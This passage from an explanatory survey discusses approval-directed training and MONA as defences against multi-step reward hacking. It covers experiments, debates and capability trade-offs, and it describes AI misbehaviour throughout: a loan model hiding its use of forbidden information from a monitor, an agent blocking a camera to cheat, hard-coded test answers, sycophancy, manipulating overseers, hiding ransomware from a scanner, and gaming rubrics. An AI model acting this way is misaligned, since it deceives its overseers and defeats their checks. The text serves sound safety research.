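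In another experiment, a model screened loan applications. It learned to use information it was supposed to ignore, without alerting a monitor, under ordinary training but not under MONA.

The test-writing result is good evidence that identical scores can produce honest or dishonest work, depending on how far back training assigns credit. It is less clear why the MONA version wrote good tests. In the podcast episode *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, host Daniel Filan asked Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, about this. If trivial tests are correct, they should score as well in the first step as thorough ones, and they are easier to write.

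Lindner answered that if the scores really were equal, training wouldn't push the model towards trivial tests, and he didn't expect the model to start with them. He also thought the scoring model had probably given thorough tests slightly higher marks, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought this was probably the main reason for the result, but the researchers hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considered the scoring model a fair stand-in for a human who finds ten tests of the empty list strange but can't say exactly what is wrong with them.

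This is the case in which Hugh rates the rewritten checklist the same as research. MONA removes the reward for setting up a hack but doesn't punish the setup. The experiment worked because the judge had a vague sense of what good work looks like. The method would be much weaker if the first step of a hack looked as good to the judge as honest work.

### When outcomes affect approval

Human approval is expensive, so developers might want to calculate it instead. A natural method is to let another model finish the task after each action and use the quality of the outcome as the action's approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task, using a frozen model whose behaviour training could not change. The hacking returned because the agent, which could no longer coordinate with its later self, learned to influence the frozen model.

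Farquhar and colleagues concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when it is carried out. In the extreme case, if the overseer waited until the task was finished and calculated each action's approval from the final reward, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from learned predictors in a small grid game where the agent can cheat by blocking a camera. The approval was one predictor's estimate of how likely the agent was to do the task as intended, minus another's estimate of how likely it was to cheat. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the approval was exact.

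That is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat at it. One of the predictors also had to learn from examples of cheating, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it can work when nobody knows what the cheating looks like.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

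Richard Ngo, one of the authors of the decoupled approval paper, published a critique of myopic training in the same year. His first argument is mathematical. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the approval for taking action *a* in situation *s*. Then there is always an ordinary reward function that leads to the same best behaviour:

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *M*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *s*′ is the situation after the action, and the maximum is the best approval available there. The formula subtracts in advance the approval that the best next action will add. If an agent keeps choosing the best actions, its total therefore equals the approval of its first action, and maximizing the total is the same as maximizing approval at each step. Ngo concluded that myopic training doesn't stop an agent from thinking far ahead. If a far-sighted judge approves of moves that win the game in fifty turns,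 the agent has to work out which moves those are, however it was trained.

Ngo noted that the equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence its training. If it can seize control of its score at certain moments, an ordinary learner has reason to steer towards those moments and a myopic one doesn't. Decoupled approval and MONA are meant for that situation, so the equivalence argument leaves the disputed claim mostly intact. Ngo objected to that claim on the grounds that a system would be unlikely to stumble on a way to seize its score. Ngo argued that a system that did seize its score would probably have wanted to beforehand, and that designers should worry about where that desire came from.

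His argument about manipulating people is more threatening. An AI might write a novel one paragraph at a time, getting approval for each, and plan for the book to be a bestseller that contains propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict where the book is going. If they predict it in detail, they imagine the propaganda itself, which sways them into approving the paragraph that leads to it.

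A supervisor who can't predict that much detail would be safe from the propaganda. But Ngo argued that the same supervisor couldn't reward other plans that depend on detail, such as making a particular bolt months before a rocket needs it. He thought it unlikely that anyone could predict in enough detail to supervise rocket building but not in enough detail to be manipulated.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author on the MONA paper, agreed that myopic training was unlikely to produce short-sighted thinking. He thought its main benefit was that small errors in approval rarely encourage a catastrophe, while small errors in a reward can. An agent rewarded for collecting berries has a reason to take over the world's farmland. A supervisor who approves of actions that lead to more berries would see the takeover beginning and object.

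Ngo answered that a supervisor who notices a takeover can also penalize it through an ordinary reward. Another participant argued that a dangerous plan would require many separate approvals to be mistaken. Ngo didn't think the approvals were independent, since the supervisor would base all of them on the same forecast of what the plan would lead to.

Ngo and Shah eventually agreed on the source of their disagreement. Ngo expected overseers of capable agents to judge an action by predicting its consequences and deciding how good they are, which brings back the faults of outcome-based rewards. Shah thought people often judge actions in other ways, and he expected the overseer, with help from other AI systems, to be more intelligent than the agent. The MONA experiments don't settle this, because the approval in them came from software, not from people judging a highly capable agent's plans.

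### The overseer who knows half the story

Filan raised the example of the novel with Lindner five years later. Lindner agreed that the manipulative plan could be optimal even under myopic training but thought a system was much less likely to learn it. Training improves a system through many small changes, each of which has to raise the score, and a half-formed plan to write propaganda usually doesn't improve the first paragraph.

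Filan then described a case in which small steps would be enough to manipulate the judge. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that is mildly intoxicating. The judge foresees that if he tried it, he would feel good and give it a thumbs up, so he approves it now. A slightly stronger version gets slightly more approval, and training steadily moves the AI toward stronger intoxicants. Lindner replied that the judge's future reward had leaked into his present approval. He also thought the judge would become suspicious if he watched a simulation of himself taking the drug and then approving of it.

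In discussing these cases, Filan concluded that the overseers most at risk are those who can tell that things will appear to go well but can't tell why. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high score gives the preparatory step no credit, and neither does one who foresees both the score and the trick behind it. For example, an AI might propose setting up a company with instructions to make a profit. The overseer correctly predicts a profit and approves, but can't foresee that the company will make it by fraud.

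Lindner considered this middle position unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, but it is more likely when the overseer relies on a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues had already warned that traders in a prediction market might see that a hidden trick would earn a high reward and raise their forecasts without mentioning the trick. This adds a risk to Christiano's plan to strengthen overseers, because advisers who predict results without explaining them could move Hugh from ignorance, which is safe, to the dangerous middle position. He would be safer with advisers who look for what is wrong with a proposal, as in Christiano's own training procedure.

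### What an agent can still do in one step

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells people what they want to hear. Someone who asks whether their symptoms are serious may rate a soothing answer above an accurate one. The soothing answer gets that rating immediately, so ignoring later ratings makes no difference. The argument about mistaken approval also still applies, because an overseer who wrongly accepts a proposal, such as the chemical that turns poisonous in certain pipes, gives it a high rating on the first step.

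A single-step hack also appeared in the test-writing experiment. The model sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test's input and returned the stored answer, which passes any set of tests without solving the problem. This happened more often with ordinary training than with MONA, and the penalty for long programs limited it. In defense of MONA, Lindner argues that such tricks are easier to notice and correct when they fit into one step.

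Remedies for the two kinds of hacking can conflict. To reduce sycophancy, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters a simulation of what happens after someone follows the advice. A rater who sees the patient in hospital will stop rewarding the soothing answer. But approval then depends on outcomes, which Farquhar and colleagues had found can bring back multi-step hacking. They recommended keeping approval based on foresight and using other methods against sycophancy, such as giving the overseer AI help.

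The designers decide how much the AI does in one step. An overseer can probably judge a step that is one line of a program, but if the step is a complete program or a fifty-page report, the AI can carry out an elaborate manipulation within that one step. Farquhar and colleagues advised making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and warned that this could severely constrain strongly superhuman systems.

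Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee that a system will behave well. A model may have picked up manipulative tendencies elsewhere in its training and act on them even though MONA never rewarded it for doing so. *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly distinguishes myopic training, which ignores later rewards, from myopic cognition, in which the system itself doesn't care about them. Myopic training isn't enough to produce myopic cognition, because a system with goals of its own might behave well to avoid being changed, even when it is trained on single actions.

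### An admired person as the judge

Byrnes has never believed that Christiano's IDA training methods would work well, and he doesn't expect them to lead to superintelligence. But he thinks approval-direction is worth keeping without them, and he sees human pride as evidence for it.

His example is a man called Alex, who takes pride in being honest. Alex greatly admires someone who values honesty, whom Byrnes also calls Hugh. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into believing that Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being disgusted by it. The plan immediately feels bad to him, so he is unlikely to go through with it even if he is sure it would work.

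In Demski's terms, the imagined Hugh is the present judge and the real Hugh, once deceived, is the future one. Byrnes attributes the feeling to Approval Reward, which he believes is part of the brain's inborn reward system. If he is right, evolution has already produced generally intelligent agents that work partly in this way, and an AI built on similar principles to the brain might too. He adds that stronger motives can outweigh pride, so Alex might deceive Hugh anyway.

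Byrnes takes two unsolved problems from Demski. An AI would evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far too many for a person to inspect, so a learned substitute has to judge them instead. Nobody knows what happens when the substitute and the human disagree. The substitute is also limited to the knowledge of the person it imitates. If an AI working on nanotechnology has an idea involving concepts its supervisor has never heard of, the substitute has no basis for approving or rejecting it. Byrnes doesn't know whether the human example leads to a solution to either problem.

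Commenters doubted that the example shows as much as Byrnes hopes. One suggested that Alex may be honest because Hugh would turn against him if he found out about the trick, which is ordinary long-term planning. Byrnes answered such doubts by saying that some people stick to their idea of a good person even when they are confident that nobody will ever know, or that the people they love will despise them for it. He only needs this to happen sometimes, because he can then study how the brain does it. The same commenter also worried that a large group of AI systems might learn to seek one another's approval, and that their values could then drift away from human values.

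Another commenter asked what would correct the imagined judge if its opinions stopped matching what is good. Byrnes acknowledged that Alex's hero could be dead or a cartoon character, and such a hero would never contradict Alex. Christiano's agent has some protection because it occasionally asks the real Hugh and adjusts its predictions to fit his answer. That correction works only if the agent has done nothing to change what Hugh will say.

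## How much ability is lost when the overseer must foresee the benefit

An agent that gets credit only for steps whose benefit its overseer can foresee will pass over harmful plans that the overseer doesn't understand, but also good ones. Christiano acknowledged this drawback when he first proposed approval-direction. He wrote on Arbital that the quality of such an agent's decisions is limited by "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability", because Arthur, the agent, does only what looks good both to itself and to Hugh, the overseer.

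Suppose Arthur is playing chess, to use his example, and can see that giving up a rook wins by force in twelve moves. If Hugh would see only a lost rook, even after hours of thought, Arthur plays something else. Arthur also plays something else if Hugh would approve of the sacrifice but Arthur isn't clever enough to work that out.

If Arthur turned out to be smarter than Hugh expected, the extra intelligence would go to waste. Christiano called this a serious problem but said people could fix it by trial and error.

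### How a judge can produce a better player

Hugh may be much better at judging a move than at finding one. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this difference in MONA, arguing that it is easier to evaluate a plan than to come up with it and carry it out. Lindner told Filan that he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it's a great idea that he wouldn't have had himself.

Besides giving Hugh more time and AI assistants, Christiano suggested having him judge very small decisions. A chess program might make billions of choices a second about which lines to examine. If each choice reflects what Hugh would say after careful thought, the whole program can be much smarter than Hugh. This works only if Hugh can tell whether a small choice is sensible without knowing what it will lead to.

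Farquhar and colleagues proved a more precise result. Suppose Hugh rates each move by how well he would do if he made it and then played the rest of the game himself. An agent that always takes the highest-rated move will do at least as well, on average, as Hugh playing alone. If Hugh's intended move gives him a 50% chance of winning and another gives him 60%, the agent plays the other. It gains in the same way whenever Hugh would have overlooked a better move. If Hugh instead rates each move by how well he would do with perfect play afterwards, the agent plays perfectly.

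Both results require accurate ratings. Hugh has to know his chances in positions he would never have reached by himself, and he probably understands those positions least.

### A test based on cost

*Concrete approval-directed agents* proposes a test for how much ability is lost. If people can automate a task at cost *c*, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it to its overseer's satisfaction at a cost not much above *c*.

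Part of the extra cost is the overseer's time. Suppose *c* is $100,000 and the overseer reviews 50 decisions at $100 an hour. If each review takes an hour, the reviews add 5% to the cost. If each takes a forty-hour week, they add $200,000 and triple the total. Christiano argued in Arbital's *ai control on cheap* that calculating this kind of training signal, such as a user's evaluation made with help from AI assistants, may not make training too much more expensive.

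Some explanations may be impossible to get, however much effort goes into them. Christiano gave the example of a drone, where it is much easier to train a controller on how well the drone flies than to build one that can explain to a person why a particular motor adjustment was right. He called training systems to give such explanations "a tall order".

### Move 37

The best-known example of a strategy that people failed to foresee comes from the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder and baffled top players, who later understood that it was brilliant. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to win games, so nobody had to see the point of the move beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

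Filan, who follows computer Go, questioned the example. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo made the move, and when he returned he thought hard about it instead of dismissing it. Commentators also seemed to understand it fairly well once they saw it. Filan thought that a good amateur would have rated the move low but a top player of the time might have rated it high. He saw a clearer loss of ability in the opening, where AI programs overturned much of what people thought they knew. Some of the programs' moves looked bad until people played out ten more moves and found that their own planned replies didn't work.

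An approval-directed agent might not have played AlphaGo's Move 37, even with top players as judges. The agent takes the action its judges rate highest, so they would have had to prefer Move 37 to every other move, and Filan noted that people at the time didn't see why it was best. Lindner suggested that a team of experts might have worked this out by debating the move. To measure how much ability is lost, Filan proposed training a Go program on a good amateur's judgement and seeing how much better than the amateur it gets.

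Move 37 is an unusually favourable case for training on results, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Giving up strategies that nobody understands makes more sense the less designers trust the score. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

### The Camera Dropbox experiment

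Farquhar and colleagues studied the trade-off in Camera Dropbox, the grid game that Heath later adapted. In most versions, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and a game lasts at most 50 steps.

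The agent can cheat by pushing one box into the camera's line of sight, pushing the other into the hole unseen, and then pushing in the first. Even if this takes all 50 steps, it earns 2 − 0.50 = 1.50, while an honest game always earns less than 1. But the agent has to spend several steps preparing before it gets the extra reward.

A program, rather than a person, gave the approval, based on how much an agent that played as intended could expect to earn after each move. The researchers varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps whose rewards the agent counts, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). They also added random errors to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight.

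With exact approval and a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. As the horizon grew, it began to cheat, at first only from starting positions where cheating took few steps. With very noisy approval, an agent with a short horizon often failed to do the task at all, and it had to look further ahead to make up for the overseer's errors. Lindner still found a range of horizons, roughly 5 to 15 steps, where the agent did the task without cheating. More noise raised the lower end of this range but hardly changed the upper end, which depends on how long the cheat takes to produce its benefit.

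In another version, the researchers used four partly transparent boxes and varied how many the agent needed to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without learning to cheat. Designers of real systems don't know how many steps the shortest cheat takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise them to make a conservative estimate.

MONA can keep an agent from discovering the cheat, and the researchers also tested whether it could remove the habit from an agent that already cheated. They started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training taught it to push in a single box instead.

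Lindner was surprised by how little the noise hurt. But he called random noise a fairly benign model of human error and thought systematic errors could be a bigger problem. A random error is as likely to raise a good move's rating as to lower it. In Go, experts had shared the same mistaken beliefs about openings, so averaging the ratings of more experts wouldn't have removed the mistakes. The experiment gives little evidence about how much ability an agent loses when its overseers all undervalue the same unfamiliar strategy.

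### Between one step and the whole task

Farquhar and colleagues call training with an adjustable horizon *M*-step myopia. In situation *s*ᵢ, the agent chooses its action *a*ᵢ to maximize

E[*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + γ*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ₊₁, *a*ᵢ₊₁) + … + γᴹ*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ₊ₘ, *a*ᵢ₊ₘ)] + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ₊ₘ₊₁, *a*ᵢ₊ₘ₊₁)

As in MONA, *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for a step, *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. The agent counts the rewards for the current step and the next *M* steps, and a single approval rating replaces all later rewards. If *M* covers the whole task, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

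Rewards beyond the horizon can still affect the agent indirectly. An agent that looks five steps ahead will look another five steps ahead when it reaches the fifth, and its present choice depends on what it will do then. Farquhar and colleagues thought this effect was hard to predict but probably more benign than planning for the whole task.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, totaling 91, and another gives −1, 10 and −100, totaling −91. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the good path. One that counts the first two compares −9 with 9 and takes the bad path. Because of examples like this, the researchers could not prove in general that a shorter horizon rules out long-term reward hacks. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step looks good by itself, and then be close enough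 to finish it.

### Six ways to build approval

Designers can also trade safety for ability by changing where approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six methods, roughly from the safest to one that is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. For a move in Go, they would work like this:

1. Hugh predicts whether the move would help him win if he played the rest of the game himself.
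2. Hugh predicts how useful the move would be if the agent played the rest, without seeing what it would play.
3. Hugh gets one of these predictions from a better predictor, such as a team of professionals or a prediction market.
4. Hugh plays out the rest of the game on a practice board and bases the rating on his result.
5. The agent plays out the rest on a practice board, and Hugh bases the rating on its result.
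6. The agent finishes the real game, and Hugh calculates the rating from the result just as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

The researchers expected the second method to be the right choice in many cases. The first is more restrictive because Hugh can approve only of plans he could complete himself. The third might have found Move 37, but it requires Hugh to trust predictors who may foresee a high score without mentioning the trick behind it.

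From the fourth method on, ratings depend on what happens after the move. This is harmless in Go, because a practice board reproduces the game exactly and the rules decide who won. Outside Go, an agent might nudge Hugh into completing a harmful plan without his noticing. A simulation also leaves out parts of the real world, though this has the small advantage that training can't teach the agent to exploit those parts.

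### Results that a computer can check

Much of the progress in AI in 2025 and 2026 came from training on outcomes, which MONA avoids. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on checkable results as highly effective in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a final answer or a set of tests can show whether the work is correct. AI systems have also settled famous open problems in mathematics with proofs that a computer can check step by step. A proof checker accepts any proof in which each step follows from the ones before, even if the middle looks pointless to every mathematician. Training on its results can therefore reward steps whose benefit no human foresaw, as with Move 37 in Go.

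These successes are good evidence that an overseer who must see the point of every step would sometimes hold a system back. They are weaker evidence against approval-direction in general, because Christiano allowed overseers to judge an AI by its results. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, he wrote that when direct feedback is available, the overseer can let the AI do the task and then score its performance, so the AI doesn't have to explain itself. He made exceptions for tasks where people can't tell whether the AI has succeeded, tasks that take a very long time, and trials that would let the AI interfere with its own evaluation.

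Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, want approval never to depend on an action's observed consequences. The two positions still agree about a proof that a model writes in one go, because the proof is a single action and its immediate reward under MONA can include the checker's verdict.

Christiano's rule and MONA differ when the model writes part of a proof, runs the checker, reads the errors and tries again. Farquhar and colleagues end a step whenever the environment returns a response that the agent can react to, so this task has many steps. Christiano's rule lets the overseer score all of the work by the finished proof. Under MONA, the final verdict counts only towards the last step, and earlier steps get credit only if the overseer can see why they help.

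| What the agent does | Christiano's concrete version | MONA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes a whole proof in one step | Score it with the checker | Score it with the checker |
| Works on a proof over many steps | May score all the work by the finished proof | Judge each earlier step by its expected benefit |
| Works where it could interfere with the checker | Don't rely on the result | Judge each earlier step by its expected benefit |

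MONA's rule is stricter because crediting every step for the final result would also credit a step that tampered with the checker. Christiano's exception for interference covers this danger, but designers have to recognize when it applies. Farquhar and colleagues would exclude later results from approval altogether because they expect people to miss some cases once agents are very capable.

One example is an agent that learns to make money by using a computer and starts sending ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If training rewards profit and penalizes whatever the scanner catches, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An overseer who judged the compression in advance would see no benefit in it, even without suspecting anything, so the agent would get no credit.

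How much the lost ability matters depends on how closely the measured result matches what people want. A proof of the right statement matches very closely, and most of the remaining danger lies in what the agent might do to other computers while it works. Profit is a much worse measure, because many ways of making money harm someone. In such cases, requiring foresight may rule out some useful strategies, but part of the apparent loss in ability is that the agent no longer makes money through crime.

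### Tasks that no checker can settle

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, concludes that training on checkable results fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can verify the answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first results on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

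Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat these tests regularly with better models, so the result may not last. The result also doesn't show that the lack of a checker caused the gap, since open-ended research is hard for other reasons. But the reviewers could tell that the finished papers weren't good enough, and training on approval needs judgements like theirs.

An approval-directed agent also loses less ability on these tasks than it does in Go. AlphaGo could learn a move that nobody understood because the rules determined who won. If every expert misunderstands a brilliant research plan, no available training signal will distinguish it from a bad one, at least until the results come in. Christiano's test compares approval-direction with what people could otherwise automate, and on these tasks the alternatives also depend on someone's judgement.

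Researchers now often supply that judgement through a rubric, a list of criteria against which a language model scores each answer. *EvoRS* (2026) describes a move from broad principles to criteria for particular tasks or questions, and then to methods that write or update the criteria during training. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) uses rubrics to train models that build applications. People use their knowledge of the field, with help from a language model, to set requirements such as a panel opening after a click. The trained model can meet these requirements in any way that works.

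Rubrics can improve on a single overall mark. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) cites earlier work that reported relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and 7% on a set of difficult science questions. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a modest gain in an experiment with 402 prompts and about seven expert-selected criteria for each. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined.

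Rubric-based scoring resembles approval-direction in that a model predicts how people's standards apply to an answer and scores it without waiting to see its consequences. It also limits ability in a similar way, because the people who write a rubric have to foresee what a good answer will contain. An answer that is better in some way they didn't list gets no credit for it.

Training can even make answers worse overall. In experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model had improved mainly on criteria that reward including something, such as completeness. Using a stronger model to check the criteria didn't prevent this when the rubric left out important faults. *ImpossibleRubrics* gives an example in which the available evidence couldn't settle the question.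 Under a rubric written by a language model, a dishonest answer that treated missing evidence as showing a probability of zero scored higher than one that stayed within the evidence.

Hugh could recognize such a fault without having listed it in advance. But he has to spend time on every action he reviews, while people who write a rubric can set the criteria once and leave the scoring to a machine.
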